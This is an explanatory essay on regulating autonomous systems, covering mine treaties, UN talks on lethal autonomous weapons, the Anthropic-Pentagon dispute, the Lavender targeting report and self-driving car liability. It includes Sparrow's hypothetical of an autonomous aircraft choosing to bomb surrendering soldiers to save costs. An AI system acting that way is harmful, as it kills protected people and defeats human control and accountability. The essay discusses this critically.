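The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines designed to explode from the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". This covers some uses of the American Claymore, a curved plastic case that stands on the ground and fires about 700 steel balls in one direction. A soldier can set it off with a hand switch at the end of a cable, or can stretch a tripwire across a path and walk away. The explosive and the steel balls are the same in both arrangements, but the treaty forbids only the second, because the victim sets off the mine.

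Besides autonomy, the negotiators were concerned that mines stay live for decades after a war, and that farmers and children step on them. The treaty also bans mines that destroy themselves after a few hours or days, which the United States wanted to keep. This suggests that the lasting danger was not the only reason for the ban.

An older agreement, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), takes a more graded approach. It has separate protocols for different weapons, and its protocol on mines, as amended in 1996, lets troops set a tripwired Claymore in an unfenced area for up to 72 hours. Their unit must be close by, and soldiers must watch the area to keep civilians out, which puts a human on the loop.

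The kind of target matters as well. The Ottawa Convention does not cover mines designed to be set off by vehicles. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions even exempts some weapons partly for their autonomy. To qualify, a weapon must have fewer than ten submunitions, and each must weigh more than four kilograms, be able to detect and engage a single target, and have electronic systems to destroy or deactivate itself. A submunition designed to detect tanks is less likely to hit a farmhouse than one that simply falls.

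Support for the mine ban has weakened. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Convention in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) links these withdrawals to Russian threats. The five countries have borders to defend against a much larger army, and a minefield can hold up an attack even where few soldiers are stationed. Autonomy attracts these countries because it saves labor, which is also what makes it dangerous in a swindler's hands. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty doesn't provide for suspension and a country at war can't complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

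### Who answers for the machine's choice

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that arises with machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. People are normally responsible only for what they can foresee and control. A learning machine changes the rules it follows, so the manufacturer no longer knows them, and the operator never knew them. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over some of the machine's actions to deserve blame for them.

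Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied this idea to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

1. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the military that the system might choose badly. The more autonomous it is, the less its choices reflect their instructions.
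2. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they order artillery fire. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame an officer for a choice she did not make and could not control.
3. The machine did choose, but nobody can punish it, because it cannot suffer.

Sparrow adds the premise that a war is just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

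The weakest step concerns the officer. If she knew that the aircraft might attack surrendering soldiers, she risked their lives, which is an ordinary reason to blame someone. If she didn't know because nobody had tested it, launching it was reckless. That leaves cases where the military tested the aircraft carefully and it still did something no one expected. Such accidents happen with ordinary weapons too, and few people think they make a war unjust.

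The legal version of the argument is harder to dismiss. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, an officer can be criminally liable for crimes by her subordinates that she should have prevented. A drone can't commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't make her liable for what it does, just as no one can be guilty of aiding and abetting if there is no wrongdoer. The International Criminal Court also generally requires intent and knowledge, so a careless launch is usually not a war crime there.

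But the same is true of weapons with human crews. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none, saying they hadn't known the building was a hospital. Autonomy would make such cases more common.

Governments that oppose new rules reply that states and commanders remain responsible whatever weapon they use. A state owes compensation when its forces break the laws of war, even if no court convicts anyone. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the main draft in the UN talks, states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This rules out holding the weapon responsible, but it doesn't identify the person who should answer for an unexpected strike. A government could pass a law making the officer who authorizes a launch answerable even for the weapon's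 reasonable mistakes, as the Restatement does with the owner of a spring gun. Few officers would welcome such a law, but it would answer Sparrow's objection without a ban.

### Dignity, mistakes and numbers

Some opponents would object even if the blame were clear. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine should not decide who dies, because it has no grasp of what a death means. Human Rights Watch also objects to the loss of dignity, and warns that software may misjudge some groups of people more often than others. The dignity argument applies however accurate the machine is. But a soldier killed by artillery doesn't receive much individual consideration either. The argument is most persuasive against weapons that match people to a profile, and has little to do with a drone that attacks empty radar stations.

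Unpredictability is a more practical objection, and it depends heavily on where the weapon operates. Suppose a drone recognizes 90 percent of military vehicles and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones. On a road with 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles, it would target nine military vehicles and about ten civilian ones, so more than half of its attacks would be mistakes. At a desert position with 50 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles, it would target 45 tanks and, on average, 0.2 civilian vehicles. The software is equally accurate in both places, so a manufacturer's accuracy figure can't show by itself whether a weapon is lawful to use.

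In a related proposal, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommends restricting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships (*Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). These objects remain military however they are being used. A bus that carries troops in the morning may be a lawful target then, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

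The roboticist Ronald Arkin, by contrast, has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no fear or anger and doesn't need to shoot first to save itself, so it can hold fire until there is more certainty. He also pointed to a US Army survey in which about one in ten American soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Russia's delegate made a similar claim at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, saying that these weapons have big advantages and can reduce harm, according to a transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

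Arkin's argument is about what machines might eventually be able to do, and he supported a moratorium until they could do it. The argument is also stronger for some targets than for others. Machines have become far better at perception, which is what recognizing a tank requires, but recognizing that a wounded man reaching into his jacket wants to surrender requires a guess about his intentions. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

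The last argument is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, because one person could launch as many as he can afford. An army with 20 pilots can steer about 20 FPV drones at once. A million dollars would buy more than 2,000 drones at the Vyriy-10-TFL-1's price of less than $500. Drones that choose their own targets would cost more, but nobody would need to train 2,000 pilots. The argument passes the fixed-capability test, since putting a pilot back behind each drone restores the limit on how many can be used at once. It also applies to people whom the laws of war don't restrain. The ICRC expects armed groups and criminals to acquire or modify such weapons, and a rule about how armies use them wouldn't stop that.

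### What the UN draft would forbid

Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the CCW, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, did the drafting.

The *Rolling text* of December 2025 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats selection as the core of the definition. A weapon still meets the definition if a person sets general parameters for its targets, such as "armored vehicles".

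Before the group adopted its final report in September 2026, In den Bosch put some understandings on the record, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what the system "is capable of", and the group had rejected proposals to define it by purpose or primary function. It therefore covers a drone that can choose its own targets, even if its makers intended it mainly for piloted flight. He also distinguished between a particular formation that soldiers have selected and a class of targets within which the machine decides what to hit. On that reading, the definition covers a drone that searches a road for anything resembling a truck, but probably not the Vyriy-10-TFL-1, whose pilot chooses the target.

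Swiss diplomats call the structure a "two-tier approach" that prohibits some systems and regulates the rest, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In the December draft, the first tier forbids the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. It also forbids the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. Human Rights Watch objects that these prohibitions largely repeat existing law. The law already prohibited the use of a weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever its degree of autonomy.

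The second tier requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the weapons that remain. Under the draft, a state can exercise this control without having a person approve each strike, by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The state should also keep the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, and make sure that someone can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself. These measures resemble three of the properties in the online-shop example: time between checks, range of actions and ease of stopping.

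Campaigners generally prefer the term "meaningful human control", which the British organization Article 36 popularized in 2013. Human Rights Watch cares less about the term than about getting an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control, whereas the draft only tells states to maintain it. Türkiye put the narrowest reading on record, that control and human judgment don't create any new legal standard and don't mean constant direct control at every phase. A commander who programs a drone to hunt for targets in a ten-kilometer square for an hour might therefore comply with the rule in one government's view and break it in another's.

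The September report is weaker than the draft. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for changes that removed references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. In den Bosch had already dropped a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that can't comply with the law. He explained that some delegations wouldn't accept "shall", because it is treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Some observers also objected to the paragraph because they thought its exception for training and countermeasures would let states keep prohibited weapons, as Acheson (2026) describes in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*.

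Those deletions matter for dual-use technology because they remove most of the text about makers. The remaining text mainly covers the armies that use the weapons, just as rules for inert tools cover users by default. It leaves sales of components and finished drones to national export controls.

The ICRC wants to go further and ban autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording taken almost directly from the Ottawa Convention's ban on anti-personnel mines. This is probably the most workable proposal for a ban, because it fits the evidence on where machines perform worst and would still let armies use autonomous weapons against missiles and tanks. But it would be harder to verify than the mine ban, because a drone that recognizes tanks may need only new software to recognize people, and an inspector can't see that change as easily as a tripwire or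 a pressure plate.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. In September, China had asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

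*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the last night. The majority gave up the word "protocol" and settled for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on November 21, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3:30. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it will be binding.

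ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass could look half empty. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The skeptics gave up very little, since any member can block the instrument when the experts finish.

In March, In den Bosch had warned that some countries might write a treaty outside the CCW. The Ottawa Convention came about that way. When the 1996 mine protocol fell short of a ban, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they finished in little more than a year. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. The treaty still seems to have influenced some countries that didn't join, since American forces used almost no anti-personnel mines for decades after the 1991 Gulf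 War. It is much less certain that a similar treaty could influence countries that expect autonomous drones to decide the outcome of their next war.

### Pentagon policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The United States has had its own policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023, and *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) still cites that version. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

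The directive works like a licensing rule inside the government. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some categories are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against attacks too fast for people to handle one by one. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. This arrangement is weak because the same department seeks and grants approval, and it can rewrite the rule without asking Congress.

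A dispute in early 2026 raised the question of whether a private developer may set stricter limits than the law does. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude models and wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might become important to national defense, but said that current models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person.

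Anthropic refused to give way by the Pentagon's February 27 deadline. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered a second case.

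Both sides had a reasonable point. An elected government has a better claim than a software company to decide how its army fights, and a military can't easily plan when a supplier holds a veto. But Anthropic knew more than its customer about how often the model fails, and the law usually blames a manufacturer that doesn't disclose a known weakness. The dispute also shows that a private limit achieves little when a competitor is ready to sell. If reliability is the concern, a published test that applies to every supplier would protect people better than one company's contract.

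### Twenty seconds for each target

Hurried approval is a problem in war too. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told him that Lavender rated residents on how likely they were to be militants and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. According to the sources, the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

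The Israeli military disputed this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The sources were anonymous, but there were six of them and they described the process in detail.

At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of full-time work for one person. If the 10 percent error rate held across the list, about 3,700 of the names would be wrong. An officer who checked only whether the target was a man could not catch most of those mistakes. Automation bias would make this worse, but even an officer free of it would need information to check each name against.

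The UN definition would probably not cover Lavender, because it requires a system to identify, select and engage targets. Lavender identified people and, in practice, may have selected them, but human crews dropped the bombs. A military can therefore stay outside the definition by keeping a person at the last step. A weapons treaty could close this gap, much as the SCHUFA ruling did for credit scores, by treating a target as machine-selected when the person approving it adds no real judgment.

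### What carries over to civilian technology

A ban is easier to justify for weapons than for almost anything else. Nobody has a harmless use for a drone that hunts people, so the public would lose little from forbidding it apart from its military value. A ban on AI agents that act without approval, by contrast, would also block harmless uses such as sorting email and repairing websites. Sony's defense in the Betamax case, that its product had legitimate uses, cannot be made for a warhead, but it applies to the camera, computer and recognition software that guide it. For example, the Nvidia module found in the wreckage of the Russian drone could also have steered a farm robot.

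The legal standards also differ. The laws of war permit an attack that will kill civilians if the expected deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage, but a delivery company can't defend a fatal crash by citing the commercial value of the delivery. Civilian regulators can therefore demand much more from a machine than the UN draft does. They have courts and inspectors to enforce their rules, and they don't need Russia's consent.

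Civilian regulation can borrow the drafting techniques of weapons rules more easily than the bans themselves. A civilian rule can define a system by what it is capable of, as In den Bosch's group did, so that a seller can't avoid the rule by calling autonomy a secondary feature. It can limit the area, duration and number of actions between checks, which suits a crop-spraying drone or a payment agent as well as a missile. It can also forbid a narrow combination of autonomy and target while leaving the rest of the technology alone, as the Ottawa Convention does with Claymore mines. For example, a legislature could forbid security robots from using force against a person unless a human has approved that particular use, but still let them patrol, film and call the police on their own.

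## Deciding who pays: self-driving cars

For most of the past century, a driver who hit someone paid for the damage, usually through an insurer, unless the car had failed. This made sense because drivers caused most crashes. As software takes over steering and braking, drivers can prevent fewer crashes and manufacturers can prevent more. Courts and legislatures have been dealing with this shift longer for cars than for most other autonomous products.

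### Who can prevent the crash most cheaply

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave the main economic argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that person then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. His principle compares the precautions available to different people, whereas Learned Hand's formula tests a single precaution.

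Suppose a crash does $1 million of harm. In a manual car, $100 worth of care by the driver, such as slowing down and ignoring the phone, cuts the yearly risk of a crash by 2 in 10,000. That saves $200 on average, so the driver should take the care. In a highly automated car, the same care cuts the risk by only 0.1 in 10,000, because the driver rarely touches the controls. That saves $10 on average, which doesn't justify $100 of care. But a $50 change to the car's design cuts the risk by 2 in 10,000 and saves $200, so the loss should fall on the manufacturer.

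The table also includes a car between these two. The design change is assumed to improve only the automated driving, so it does nothing for a manual car.

| | Driver's care (costs $100) saves | Design change (costs $50) saves | Who should take precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual car | $200 | $0 | Driver |
| Partly automated car | $150 | $100 | Both |
| Highly automated car | $10 | $200 | Manufacturer |

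Whether the law makes drivers or manufacturers pay for crashes matters partly because few car buyers could estimate that the better design is worth $200. If they knew this, drivers who had to pay for crashes would gladly pay $50 extra for a car with that design, and manufacturers would supply it. One could then argue, following the economist Ronald Coase, that either rule would lead to the same design. But that argument leaves out pedestrians, who have no contract with the manufacturer.

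The partly automated car is the difficult case because the manufacturer and the driver should both take precautions. Making the driver pay for everything leaves the manufacturer little reason to make the car safer, while making the manufacturer pay for everything gives the driver less reason to watch the road. Small planes provide evidence of the second effect. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against their manufacturers once a plane was 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that accidents became less likely after a plane passed that age, and that owners and pilots put more into training and safety. Pilots, like drivers of partly automated cars, can do a lot to prevent a crash.

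Under negligence law, courts decide whether each party took reasonable care and divide the loss if neither did. This works well when most drivers are careful. Suppose a $50 change to each car would prevent crashes that cost an average of $100 per car. A manufacturer that leaves out the change has to pay the full $100, so it is better off making the change. But if most drivers are careless too, juries will divide the loss. At a one-third share, the manufacturer expects to pay about $33, so leaving out the change is cheaper. Drivers tend to stop paying attention when a car steers itself, so a manufacturer can save money because its customers are predictably careless.

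### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane road with almost no lighting. He had turned on Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane and limited it to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was badly injured. McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking.

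Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, level 2 on the SAE scale, so McGee still had to watch the road. He accepted that stopping at signs was his job. He settled with the victims separately, and Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla.

Tesla's defense was that the driver alone had caused the crash. Judge Beth Bloom refused to end the case on that ground, because an injury can have several legal causes if each contributed substantially. McGee's inattention was also one of the risks that the victims accused Tesla of creating. They had two main complaints about the design:

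- The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers turn Autopilot on anywhere from a motorway to a county road. Federal investigators had recommended limiting where it would work after a fatal crash in 2016.
- Tesla checked on drivers mainly by sensing their grip on the steering wheel, according to the defense law firm WSHB. In three months McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car shut Autopilot off because he wasn't paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot running. Tesla recorded this but didn't stop it.

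The car had also detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe but had not braked or sounded an alarm. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee had switched off the automatic braking by pressing the accelerator.

Tesla's best argument was about causation. The victims' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in an ordinary car too, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The judge let the jury decide whether Autopilot helped cause the crash, because the experts had also explained how it encourages complacency.

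Tesla's marketing was relevant to whether it had to warn drivers. Under Florida law, a manufacturer need not warn people about an obvious danger, and Tesla said nothing could be more obvious than the danger of not watching the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a crash, which was less obvious given the product's name and a Tesla commercial that said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons." Tesla's own surveys had found that a significant number of consumers thought "Autopilot" meant the car could drive itself. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, but the test is what a reasonable person would have understood. He testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would stop for a parked car.

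The marketing also supported the claim for punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. In a Florida case about a car's design, such damages require a reckless disregard for life comparable to that in manslaughter. Bloom let the jury consider them because investigators had warned Tesla, Tesla had the technology to restrict Autopilot, and its public statements had arguably played down the risks. In Calabresi's terms, overselling a car is particularly bad because it makes drivers less careful and a more modest name would cost very little.

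In August 2025 the jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million and found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026).

A one-third share would leave the manufacturer's incentive too weak, as in the example of the $50 design change. But with punitive damages, Tesla owed nearly 1.9 times the victims' entire loss. That would be too much if juries awarded it in every case, but about right if only about half of such crashes led to a successful claim. The real fraction is probably far lower. Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023) mentions two Autopilot trials in California that Tesla won that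 year, and many other suits have ended in dismissal or settlement.

A manufacturer's liability also depends on who is hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who was 67 percent at fault would collect nothing. The same design flaw could therefore cost Tesla $243 million if it killed a bystander and nothing if it killed the driver.

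In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The appeal was still pending in July, when the attorneys general of all three states filed a brief supporting Tesla.

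Part of the appeal is about how to calculate the cap on punitive damages, which Florida generally sets at three times compensatory damages. Bloom used the victims' full $129 million, which gives a cap of $387 million. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that only Tesla's share counts, which would lower the cap to about $128 million and save Tesla $72 million. The brief also cites *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court didn't let the plaintiff seek punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Bloom had distinguished *Banner* because the evidence there was much less developed.

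The case also shows how much a liability rule depends on records the manufacturer holds. Few victims could afford to find an independent researcher to recover those records. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after one such researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims did not exist.

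### How people divide the blame

Edmond Awad and colleagues studied how the public divides blame in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read stories in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. In some stories the human drove and the machine could intervene, and in others the roles were reversed. When only one had made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient with the makers of faulty systems, and suggested that legislators set the safety standards instead.

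In a 2022 study, Niek Beckers and colleagues asked people about crashes in partly automated cars where the driver had little chance of taking over in time. Participants recognized that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid, but still blamed the driver most. This suggests that explaining the handover studies to a jury might not change its verdict much.

People aren't generally lenient toward machines, though. In a 2021 study by Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado, participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes in the same situations, including situations they considered harder for the machine. The lenient judgments seem to depend on a human at the wheel who also did something wrong. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes this pattern well, and the pattern gives manufacturers a reason to keep a human at the wheel.

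The *Benavides* verdict only partly fits the pattern. The jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver, as these experiments would predict, but the $200 million it awarded in punitive damages was not lenient. The jurors may have been harsher than the experiments' participants because they heard two weeks of evidence about a company's decisions, including what it knew about its customers' behavior and how it advertised the product, while the participants read only short stories about a machine's mistake. A single verdict can't establish that this was the reason.

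### Proposals for cars that nobody drives

When a car drives itself entirely, there is no careless driver to share the blame, but a victim suing for negligence or a defective design would still have to show what was wrong with the software. Two American law professors have proposed ways to avoid this difficulty.

In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Mark Geistfeld argues that existing product liability law can settle most questions about who pays. Every car of a given model runs the same driving system, so a court can judge the design by the whole fleet's record. If testing before sale shows that the system is at least twice as safe as conventional cars, Geistfeld would treat the design as reasonably safe. The manufacturer would also have to disclose the remaining risk to buyers by stating the car's yearly insurance premium. The manufacturer would still be strictly liable for broken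 hardware and programming errors, and usually for hacking. Geistfeld wants federal regulators to adopt this standard so that manufacturers don't face different ones in different states.

Geistfeld's fixed standard would make liability much more predictable, but would give companies little reason to exceed it. Suppose a system is already 2.5 times as safe as conventional cars, and its maker finds a $50 change that would save $200. The maker should make the change under Calabresi's principle, but Geistfeld's standard would let it leave the change out unless regulators raised the requirement as the technology improved.

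Steven Shavell proposed a more radical change in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). He would make owners strictly liable for crashes, but have them pay the damages to the government. For example, suppose two automated cars collide and each owner loses $500,000. The crash wouldn't have happened if either car had stayed at home, so each owner should take the whole $1 million loss into account. Under ordinary strict liability, each pays for the other's loss and recovers his own, so each bears only $500,000.

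Who pays for a crash between two self-driving cars affects which cars people buy. A safety feature that costs $80 and cuts the risk of such a crash by 1 in 10,000 saves $100 in total expected losses, but an owner who bears half the loss saves only $50 and won't buy it. If each owner pays the government damages for the other's loss and still bears his own, the feature is worth $100 to him, and manufacturers have a reason to offer it.

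The arithmetic is right, but the scheme has practical drawbacks. Victims would have to rely on their own insurance, which many pedestrians don't have. Both owners would also save money by not reporting a crash, whereas now the victim wants to report it. Car sensors might solve that problem if the government could get the data, but *Benavides* suggests that getting it could be difficult.

### Three sets of rules

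Britain and Germany both make sure someone other than the manufacturer pays the victim promptly, and leave the search for a software fault until later.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies to cars the government has authorized as able to drive themselves safely and legally without a person monitoring them. Each must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or the software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. This immunity doesn't cover matters such as insurance, and it ends if the car signals the user to take over and she doesn't do so in the time allowed. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027.

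Under an earlier British act, from 2018, if an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An owner who fails to install a software update that he should know is critical to safety can lose coverage for his own injuries. This fits Calabresi's principle, since installing an update is one of the few easy precautions an owner can still take.

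McGee would have had no immunity under the British rules, because Autopilot required him to watch the road. But the 2024 act also makes it a crime to advertise a car in a way likely to confuse people into thinking it can drive itself when the government hasn't authorized it to. A regulator could act on a misleading commercial before anyone was hurt, while in Florida the commercial became important only after a death.

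German law has made the keeper of a car, usually its owner, strictly liable for the harm it causes since 1909, except in rare events such as natural disasters. The driver is also liable unless he proves he wasn't at fault. Because the keeper's liability never depended on a driver's mistake, the law needed little change for automation. In 2017 legislators doubled the limits on the keeper's liability for crashes caused by automated driving, from €5 million to €10 million for deaths and injuries and from €1 million to €2 million for property damage. Keepers of vehicles that can't exceed 20 kilometers per hour are exempt from strict liability, but in 2021 legislators removed that exemption for times when the vehicle is driving itself, because many driverless shuttles are that slow.

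The keeper is rarely the one who can prevent a software error at the lowest cost, but he is easy to find and must be insured, and his insurer has the expertise to pursue the manufacturer. Britain takes the same approach. Its weakness is that the insurer may never claim against the manufacturer. If proving a software fault costs €200,000 in expert fees, an insurer won't try to recover €30,000 for a bent fender and a broken wrist. The manufacturer then avoids paying for most small crashes. Insurers can partly correct this by charging higher premiums for models that crash more often, which makes those models harder to sell.

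| | Florida, in *Benavides* | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays an injured bystander first | Driver and manufacturer, each for its share of the fault | The car's insurer | The keeper, through an insurer |
| What the bystander must prove against that payer | Carelessness or a defect | That the automated car caused the crash | That the car caused the harm while in operation |
| How the cost reaches the manufacturer | Directly, through a lawsuit | The insurer's claim | The insurer's claim |

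In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to name on it. Since July 1, 2026, a state law known as AB 1777 has allowed officers to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice carries no fine, but a copy goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict the company's permit. The risk to the permit is probably a better incentive than a fine of a few hundred dollars, because one programming change can stop the whole fleet from making the same illegal turn.

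### Whether liability holds back safer cars

In its brief, the Chamber of Commerce calls the *Benavides* verdict an "innovation tax". It argues that Tesla was held liable because it offered one safety feature without adding others. The victims said Autopilot should not have worked on unsuitable roads, and should have watched the driver with a camera and braked for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber says these features weren't standard in 2019, and that extra braking can cause crashes when a car stops for something that isn't there. A company could avoid such lawsuits by leaving out driver assistance. The Chamber also warns that jurors judge an old design by what has since become normal.

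Florida law tells courts to judge a product by the technology available when it was made, and the warning about hindsight is fair, but two of the three features were already on sale. Cadillac's Super Cruise, introduced in 2017, worked only on highways that General Motors had mapped, and it used a camera to check whether the driver was looking at the road. It would not have switched on where McGee crashed. Learned Hand also rejected the argument from industry custom in a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*. Tugboats had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried such radios, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

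An invented example shows when the wider objection holds. Suppose 10,000 manual cars have ten serious crashes a year, each causing $1 million of harm. The same number of partly automated cars would have eight, and fully automated cars five. Assume that the driver pays for crashes in manual cars, the manufacturer pays for crashes in fully automated cars, and juries assign a third of the loss to the manufacturer for crashes in partly automated cars.

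| Yearly cost of crashes per car | Manufacturer pays | Driver pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Partly automated | $267 | $533 | $800 |
| Fully automated | $500 | $0 | $500 |

The manufacturer pays the most in crash costs for the safest car and nothing for the most dangerous one. This need not delay automation if insurance premiums reflect the risk, because the buyer of a fully automated car then saves $1,000 a year and can afford to pay the manufacturer an extra $500. But if premiums are slow to fall, or buyers don't notice the savings, the manufacturer has a reason to stop at partial automation. Punitive damages strengthen that reason. If total damages were 1.9 times the harm, the manufacturer's cost for the fully automated car would be $950, nearly the whole cost of crashes in manual cars.

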